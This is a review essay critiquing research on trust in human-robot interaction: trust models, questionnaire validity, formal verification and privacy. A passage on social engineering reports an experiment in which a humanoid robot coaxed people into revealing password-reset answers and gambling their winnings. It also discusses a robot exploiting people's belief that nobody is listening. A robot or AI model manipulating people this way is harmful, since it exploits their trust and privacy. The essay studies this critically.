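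Much of this did not show up in scores from a general trust questionnaire, which correlated at 0.93 to 0.94 with trust in tasks like those people had just seen, but at only 0.5 to 0.6 with trust in tasks of another type. Soh and colleagues therefore replaced the single trust score with a function that takes a description of any task and returns a level of trust. When the robot does one task well, trust rises for that task and, to a lesser degree, for others that the model represents as similar. For household tasks the model had never seen, the best version had an average error of 0.156 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.195 for a single-score model similar to OPTIMo.

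The model estimates how similar two tasks are from the words that describe them, which sometimes makes its predictions wrong. For example, after a household robot steered around obstacles, the model predicted a trust level of 0.83 for "Navigate to the moon".

### Capability and intention

People may also doubt a robot's intentions. In *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (2019), Xie, Bodala and colleagues had 400 people play an online game in which they could leave decisions to a simulated drone or give up points to take control. The drones differed in how capable they were and how much risk they took. Half the players believed another person was steering the drone.

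Among players who knew they had a robot, its perceived capability, its perceived willingness to take risks and the player's overall trust in it each helped to predict whether the player would leave it in charge. A model that used overall trust alone predicted these choices clearly worse. Players who liked risk were more willing to delegate to a drone they thought would take risks, and cautious players were less willing to do so, a difference that a robot tracking only overall trust would not detect.

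Kok and Soh write that capability and intention "interact" to produce reliance. This is imprecise, because the interaction Xie and colleagues tested and found was between the drone's perceived intention and the player's own preference. "Intention" in the game meant only willingness to take risks, so the experiment did not measure whether people think a robot is honest or means them well.

With theory of mind models, the robot tries to infer still more about the person. In one that Kok and Soh describe, the robot estimates how willing its partner is to switch plans. It steers a flexible partner towards the better plan and gives way to a stubborn one to keep their trust. *Getting to Know One Another* (Lee, Fong and colleagues, 2020), which Kok and Soh co-wrote, considers a robot that helps a person without knowing their goal, when neither knows what the other can do. Kok and Soh concede that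 complete models of this kind are hard to build and need more computation than a model of trust alone.

### Are people Bayesian?

Kok and Soh argue that models like OPTIMo are more appealing because cognitive scientists have found that people act in a "Bayes-rational manner". They infer that such a model gives a robot a valid approximation of the person's trust. This argument confuses the robot's use of Bayes' rule with the person's. In OPTIMo, the robot uses the rule to handle its uncertainty about the person, whose trust follows the weighted sum given earlier, with weights fitted to data. The robot's estimate can be good even if the person is irrational, as long as the sum describes them well.

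The source Kok and Soh cite also gives weaker support than they suggest. Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater's *Bayesian Brains without Probabilities* (2016) argues that the brain approximates Bayesian reasoning by drawing a small number of mental samples instead of calculating probabilities. This leads people into systematic errors, such as ignoring base rates.

Kok and Soh write that a robot's mistake can cause a disproportionate loss of trust. A Bayesian could also react strongly to one mistake, for instance if they believed that robots of this type either work every time or are defective. But a Bayesian would not keep counting each failure double forever, as the person in the worked example does. The best of the trust transfer models combined a Bayesian update with a neural network that corrected it, and Soh and colleagues concluded that trust is "not purely Bayesian". Removing the Bayesian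 part made the predictions worse, though perhaps only because they had little data. Bayes' rule looks like a useful first approximation to how people update their trust, but engineers still have to check it against data.

### The third challenge

Kok and Soh's third open challenge is to build models rich enough for real settings. Most of the models above reduce trust to one number and were fitted to short, simple tasks. Kok and Soh propose two lines of work.

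Causal mediation analysis can help explain how trust produces reliance. It splits the effect of an event on behaviour into the part that passes through trust and the part that does not. An owner who carries the next cup herself after the robot drops one may trust it less, or she may already be in the kitchen cleaning up. An experimenter can decide at random who sees the robot drop a cup, but cannot assign trust at random, so a bad mood could still lower both trust and reliance. A few researchers had tried this analysis with trust as a single number, and Kok and Soh call for it with several dimensions. This matters because players in Xie and colleagues' game who thought a human was steering reported more trust but were not significantly more likely to delegate.

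Kok and Soh raise the same concern about the diagrams behind the models, warning that engineers usually assume the arrows in a graphical model rather than discover them from data. In OPTIMo, low trust leads people to intervene, but intervening has no effect on later trust. In Chen and colleagues' model, intervening can also change later trust. Both models make usable predictions, but they would predict different effects if a designer made intervening easier.

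The other line of work uses deep neural networks to process video, sound and body signals such as skin response. The network compresses this raw data into a few hidden numbers, which a graphical model can treat like any other hidden variable. People may be unable to interpret these numbers, so Kok and Soh point to methods that try to make each one represent something recognisable. They suggest combining such networks with a causal structure that experimenters have tested. This would take far more data than 21 or 39 people can supply, and it depends on how reliably the signals reflect trust.

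Later extensions improve the beta model in other ways. *TIP* (2023) models teams of several people and several robots, where a person's trust in a robot also depends on how much teammates say they trust it. It still treats trust as a single number and assumes that teammates report their trust truthfully. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) applies the beta approach to shorter periods. It justifies using this approach by claiming that dynamic Bayesian networks, which include OPTIMo, cannot describe how trust stabilises. OPTIMo's weighted sum does have this limitation, but not all such networks do, since an engineer could build the beta update into one.

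Large language models are one way to deal with the shortage of data. In *Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Human Models for Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), Bowen Zhang and Soh used language models to predict people's responses to robots, without training the models for that task. The predictions were about as good as those of purpose-built models, and a simulated robot that used these predictions to plan reproduced the earlier table-clearing results. The predictions were sensitive to the wording of the prompt, but language models have improved greatly since then. Their predictions can also draw on common knowledge, such as the fact that a household robot cannot drive to the moon. However, a language model working from a description predicts how people in general would react, whereas Xu found that a supervisor's own traits and attitudes explained changes in trust better than the robot's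 latest actions did.

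## Measuring trust, verifying robots and protecting privacy

Researchers tested most of these models against people's ratings of their own trust, so faults in the ratings carry over to the models. The first challenge Kok and Soh identify is measuring trust well, especially outside the laboratory. The second is connecting research on people's trust with the methods engineers use to guarantee how a robot behaves. They treat privacy as part of this second challenge.

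### Questionnaires

The Trust in Automation Scale is the most widely used established questionnaire. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues first described it in a 1998 report for the US Air Force, *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, and a journal article followed in 2000. People rate 12 statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". The other seven express trust, such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is dependable". Researchers usually reverse the scores for the distrust items and average all 12.

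Kristin Schaefer designed her Trust Perception Scale-HRI (2016) specifically for robots. Kohn and colleagues (2021) explain in *Measurement of Trust in Automation* that people using the scale estimate what percentage of the time the robot will meet some criterion, such as functioning successfully, rather than report their own attitude. The full version has 40 items, and a 14-item version also suits software. The result is a trust score from 0 to 100%.

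Percentages partly provide the common scale that calibration needs, because researchers can compare an answer about how often the robot functions successfully with its actual success rate. They cannot compare the total score in this way, because it also covers qualities such as friendliness, which have no success rate.

Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman's Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust comes closer to Kok and Soh's idea that trust has several dimensions. Ayoub, Kerr and Villing's *An Exploration of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* describes a 20-item version with separate scores for reliability, competence, ethics, transparency and benevolence.

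### "Objective" measures

A questionnaire interrupts whatever the person is doing, so researchers have looked for signs of trust that they can record in the background. Some use eye trackers to measure how often a person checks on the robot, assuming that people watch a machine less when they trust it. Electrodes on the skin detect sweating, which increases with arousal, and electrodes on the scalp detect brain activity. Software can analyse a person's voice or facial expressions. Researchers also use economic games, which measure trust by how much money a player hands to a partner who may not return any of it.

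Most of these measures can be taken continuously, so a robot could respond to them in real time. But factors other than trust can affect all of them. People sweat when they are hot or excited, they may watch a robot because it is interesting, and a generous player may hand over money without expecting any back. Kok and Soh put "objective" in quotation marks and argue that these measures need the same checks as a questionnaire.

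### Three complaints

Kok and Soh first complain that researchers seldom use confirmatory factor analysis. Factor analysis finds groups of questionnaire items whose answers rise and fall together, which suggests that the items in a group reflect the same underlying quality. Exploratory factor analysis derives the groups from the data, while confirmatory factor analysis tests whether new data fit groups that researchers specified beforehand. Many trust questionnaires had undergone only exploratory analysis, so some of their groups could reflect chance patterns in one sample.

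The second complaint is that almost nobody tests measurement invariance. Suppose two groups trust a robot equally and rate two statements about it from 1 to 5. Both groups average 3 for "The robot is reliable". For "I could depend on the robot", the first group averages 3 again, but the second averages 4, because its members take "depend on" to mean only that the robot would be of some help. The overall scores are 3.0 and 3.5, even though trust is the same. Testing more people would only make the misleading gap statistically significant.

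Psychologists check for this by modelling each answer as

answer = starting point + weight × trust + error

Researchers first test whether the items cluster the same way in both groups of people, then whether the weights match, and finally whether the starting points match. Average scores can be safely compared only if all three hold. In the example, the second item's starting point is one point higher in the second group.

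Invariance can also fail over time. After a robot drops a cup, its owner may apply a stricter standard of "reliable", so the score falls further than trust does. Trust-repair experiments that compare scores before and after a failure depend on this standard staying the same. Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, but an apology could still change how people interpret an item about sincerity.

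The third complaint is that nobody knows how reliable most objective measures are. Reliability here means consistency, or how much of the variation in a measure reflects real differences between people instead of noise. It limits how strongly two measures can correlate:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one × reliability of the other)

Suppose the true correlation between trust measured by a questionnaire and sweating measured by a skin sensor is 0.7. If the questionnaire's reliability is 0.9 and the sensor's is 0.4, researchers will observe a correlation of about 0.42. Without the reliability figures, they cannot tell whether the correlation is low because the sensor is noisy or because sweating has little to do with trust.

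### Whether measurement has improved

Researchers have since done much of the confirmatory work on the Trust in Automation Scale. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) had 540 people read short descriptions of AI systems, including a self-driving car and an assistant for choosing phone plans, that had performed well or badly, or had acted fairly or unfairly. Trust scores were clearly higher for the better systems. Trust scores and the other variables in the analysis together accounted for more than 70% of the variation in people's intentions to use a system. However, participants reported their trust and intentions in the same sitting, and none of them used the systems.

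Jian and colleagues proposed that trust and distrust are opposite ends of one dimension, but McGrath and colleagues found two factors, one for the distrust items and one for the trust items. When they tested this grouping on their second sample, the comparative fit index was good (0.96, where 0.95 or more counts as good), but the root mean square error missed its cut-off (0.09, where good means below 0.06). *Psychometric properties of the Chinese version of the trust between People and Automation Scale* (2022) reports a better fit for the same two factors, at 0.97 and 0.05. Comparing national averages would still require a test of invariance, because a good fit in each language does not show that a 5 in Chinese means the same as a 5 in English.

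When a trust questionnaire measures two factors, a single average can be misleading. Someone who gives 6 for "I am confident in the system" and 6 for "I am wary of the system" averages 4 once the second item is reversed. Someone with no strong view who gives 4 for both gets the same average. For this kind of reason, an Army Research Laboratory report (2024) re-analyses earlier trust data with two factors. However, the second factor might come partly from the wording, since people often answer negative statements differently from positive ones, whatever the subject.

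McGrath and colleagues also made a three-item version of their scale, covering confidence, reliability and trust, for studies that need repeated measurements. It distinguished a good phone-plan assistant from a bad one at least as well as the full scale did. It has no items on distrust or integrity, so it would suit a study of a robot's competence better than one of its honesty.

A broader picture comes from Saad, Roesler and colleagues (2026), in *The human-robot interaction scale database*, who rated 53 questionnaires on 13 criteria for sound development and testing. Newer questionnaires scored higher, with a correlation of 0.56 between year and rating, and Saad and colleagues conclude that quality is "unambiguously improving". That correlation covers questionnaires on every subject, from workload to the uncanny valley. The seven on trust do not follow it:

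| Trust questionnaire | Year | Items | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in Automation (Jian) | 2000 | 12 | 46% |
| HRI Trust Scale | 2012 | 36 | 77% |
| Trust in Industrial Human-Robot Collaboration | 2016 | 10 | 85% |
| Trust Perception Scale-HRI (Schaefer) | 2016 | 40 or 14 | 31% |
| Trust in Automation (Körber) | 2019 | 19 | 62% |
| Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust | 2021 | 16 | 62% |
| Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, version 2 | 2023 | 20 | 23% |

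Malle and Ullman's questionnaire, the newest, has the lowest rating, perhaps unfairly. Each rating covers what one paper reported, and according to the HRI Scale Database, they spread their development work over more than one. The top-rated questionnaire contains items such as "I knew the gripper would not drop the components", which make little sense for a companion robot. Jian and colleagues' questionnaire lost marks partly because they tested single words and then turned them into statements. It is unclear whether they ever tested the statements, according to the database's page on *Trust in Automation* (2025).

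None of the 13 criteria requires a test of invariance, so a questionnaire can score 100% without one. Vagnetti, Camp and colleagues (2024) looked for such tests in *Instruments for Measuring Psychological Dimensions in Human-Robot Interaction*, a systematic review of 27 instruments for social and domestic robots. They found one, for a four-item questionnaire on whether children intend to use a robot, which its developers had compared between boys and girls in a sample of 87 children. A questionnaire passes this kind of test when researchers find no difference, and with so few children they could easily have missed one. Kok and Soh's second complaint therefore stands almost unchanged.

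Better questionnaires also help only if researchers use them as written. In a count that Saad and colleagues cite, 889 of 1,464 papers from two major HRI conferences between 2015 and 2021 used questionnaires, and 92% of those used ones the researchers had made up or altered. Most of that period came before Kok and Soh's review, so the figure cannot show whether habits have changed since. Unaltered questionnaires can also have weaknesses. Pithayarungsarit, Saad and Trafton (2026) pooled public data from studies that had used the original wording of two popular HRI scales. They found only moderate support for the scales' factor structures, and limited evidence that the structures held across different types of stimulus.

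Researchers have made less progress outside the laboratory. Gul and colleagues found that studies of older adults' trust in assistive robots mostly took place in laboratories and relied on self-report, and that many recruited healthy people without age-related disabilities. They propose combining subjective and objective measures. This could reveal when the two disagree, but researchers would still need to know how reliable each is to decide which to believe.

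### What a proof covers

Trustworthiness is a property of the robot, so assessing it requires different tools from measuring trust. Engineers can test a robot many times, but they cannot rule out failures this way. If a robot hands over 1,000 objects without dropping any, its true drop rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level.

In formal verification, engineers write a mathematical model of the system that lists its possible states and how it moves between them. They then state a precise requirement, for example that the robot never releases an object unless the person is holding it. In model checking, the most common method, a program examines every state the model can reach and either proves that the requirement always holds or finds a sequence of events that breaks it. If the model includes probabilities, the program can also calculate whether, for example,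 at least 95% of handovers will succeed.

The result is certain for the model, but it applies to the actual robot only if the model describes the robot, its sensors and the person accurately enough. It is useful only if the engineers also chose the right requirement. People are the hardest part to model. For example, an engineer might prove the handover safe by assuming that people look at an object as they take it. The proof would not cover someone who turns to answer a colleague while reaching for the object.

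Matt Webster, David Western and colleagues (2020) addressed this problem in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, which Kok and Soh call pioneering. Their robot passed table legs to a person who was assembling a table. Before letting go, it used its sensors to check the person's gaze, hand position and pressure on the leg. The team examined the handover using a model checker, simulation-based tests, and experiments with people and a real robot.

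Each method makes up for a weakness in the others. A model checker covers every case but needs a simplified model, simulation adds physical detail but samples only some cases, and a real experiment needs no model but allows few trials. When the results disagreed, the team looked for the cause and revised the models or the requirements until the results matched. Agreement between the three is better evidence than a proof alone, though all three can still share a mistake, such as a requirement that omits an unforeseen danger.

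Webster and colleagues checked safety and correct operation, which affect whether the robot deserves trust. A person who does not know about the proof, or does not understand it, may still distrust the robot.

### Trust as an operator in a logic

Xiaowei Huang, Marta Kwiatkowska and Maciej Olejnik (2019) brought human trust into verification in *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems*. They define trust as one agent's subjective evaluation of another's ability to complete a task, which may lead the first to rely on the second. They extend a standard logic for probabilities and time with operators for beliefs, goals, intentions and trust. One operator covers trust in competence, roughly that the other agent could do the task, and another covers trust in disposition, that it would.

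An engineer could use this logic to state that a patient will eventually trust a delivery robot, with at least a given probability, to bring the right medicine. The logic also has an operator for the actual probability of an event, so the engineer could in principle write calibration as a requirement that whenever the patient's trust that the robot will succeed is at least 0.9, the robot's chance of success is also at least 0.9. That would rule out overtrust above this level, and a similar statement could rule out undertrust.

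Huang and colleagues proved that the general problem of checking such statements is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can give the right answer in every case. Much of the difficulty comes from beliefs, because they depend on everything an agent has observed and an interaction can go on indefinitely. They also found restricted versions of the logic and the system for which an algorithm exists, and in some cases a fast one.

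The result shows that trust can be checked automatically in limited settings, but not that the formulas describe real patients. The framework calculates beliefs by conditioning probabilities on what an agent has seen, but people in the trust transfer experiments did not update their trust purely in this way. An engineer could therefore prove that the modelled patient's trust is calibrated when the real patient's is poorly calibrated. Kok and Soh warn that guarantees are meaningful only if the model adequately represents the interaction. This warning is especially important here because a person's hidden state is much harder to check than the position of a gripper.

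Kok and Soh also want tools that can handle more complex interactions. Livia Lestingi, Mehrnoosh Askarpour and colleagues made progress on this in *A Deployment Framework for Formally Verified Human-Robot Interactions* (2021), with models of service robots that include a person's growing fatigue. They used statistical model checking, in which a program runs many random simulations of the model and estimates the probability of success. This method can handle larger models than an exhaustive search can, but it produces an estimate instead of a proof. In *Analyzing the Impact of Human Errors on Interactive Service Robotic Scenarios via Formal Verification* (2024), Lestingi and colleagues added human mistakes to the models. Including fatigue and mistakes makes the modelled person more realistic without requiring the model to represent trust.

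### What people tell robots

A robot that works perfectly can still harm people by passing on what they say in front of it. Kok and Soh worry most about vulnerable people, such as children, who may grow fond of a robot and confide in it without realising that it records them.

In *Trust and Social Engineering in Human Robot Interaction* (2018), Alexander Aroyo, Francesco Rea and colleagues tested how far a robot could exploit people. About 60 people joined a treasure hunt for a cash prize, guided by iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot. The robot first asked personal questions, including the kind banks use to reset passwords. It offered hints during the search and later encouraged people to gamble their winnings on finding one more object. Many people answered the questions, took the hints and accepted the gamble.

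Kok and Soh take this as experimental evidence that others can exploit trust in robots. The experiment shows that a robot can obtain such information, but it is weaker evidence that trust was the reason, because everyone played with the same robot and there was no comparison with one designed to inspire less trust. People may also have answered out of politeness, or because they assumed that a university laboratory would keep their answers safe. They might have revealed just as much to a person or a tablet asking the same questions.

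In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Gale Lucas, Jonathan Gratch and colleagues studied disclosure that could benefit the speaker. They recruited 239 adults for a health-screening interview with a virtual human, an animated character on a screen. They told some people that a computer controlled the character and others that a person did. Those who believed it was a computer reported being less afraid to disclose things about themselves and tried less to make a good impression. They also showed sadness more intensely, and observers rated them as more willing to disclose.

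Kok and Soh write that trust in virtual humans encouraged patients to reveal medical information they would have withheld from a real doctor. The experiment involved no real doctor, and the participants were members of the public who had answered an advertisement. The two groups differed in whether they thought another human was listening. Those who thought nobody was listening may have opened up because they felt safe from judgement, without trusting the interviewer any more than the other group did. If so, the benefit depends on the belief that nobody is listening, and a robot that sends its recordings to a clinic or a manufacturer would be exploiting a false belief.

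People seem to care about privacy when the risk is described to them concretely. In *Do Privacy Concerns About Social Robots Affect Use Intentions?*, Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux (2021) described a fictional robot to people in either a more or a less privacy-friendly version, with the same functions. People were significantly more willing to use the more privacy-friendly version. An earlier survey by the same researchers, which asked about social robots in general, found no significant link between privacy concerns and willingness to use a robot. Both studies measured only intentions, not actual use.

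### Differential privacy and rules

One of Kok and Soh's remedies is differential privacy, which adds random noise to data or results. It guarantees that changing one person's data changes the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε, where engineers choose ε. A smaller ε gives more privacy but less accuracy.

Suppose a company wants to know how many of its robots' users have Parkinson's disease. Each robot has a 75% chance of reporting the truth and a 25% chance of reporting the opposite, so the factor is 3 and ε is about 1.1. If 10% of users have the disease, about 30% of the reports will be positive. The company can subtract the 25% it would expect if no users had the disease, then double the remainder to recover the 10%. A single positive report raises the chance that a particular user has the disease only from 10% to 25%.

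Adding noise works well for statistics about many people, but it does much less against the dangers that Kok and Soh describe. A robot that steadies its owner's hand needs accurate information about whether the owner has a tremor, and it would be useless if that information were wrong a quarter of the time. Noise in published statistics also doesn't stop a thief who gets the original recordings, or a robot that asks for the answers to a bank's security questions.

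For those cases, Kok and Soh turn to robot ethics and the law. Rules can forbid a maker to record certain conversations, which protects people whether or not they understand the technology. Consent is a weaker safeguard because people may not know what they are agreeing to. Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux describe a study of Snackbot, a robot that delivered snacks in an office, in which most participants did not understand what data it collected. Some did not consider that it could sense objects behind it, apparently because it had a humanlike shape.

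Rules also have to separate helpful disclosure from exploitation, although the robot may behave the same way in both. A robot health interviewer and a fraudster's robot both put people at ease and ask personal questions. A law can more easily control who receives the answers, for what purpose and how long they may keep them. Engineers could then use formal verification to check some of those limits, such as that a robot's software never sends a recording to anyone outside the clinic. The proof would not need a model of the patient's mind, because this requirement concerns only the software.
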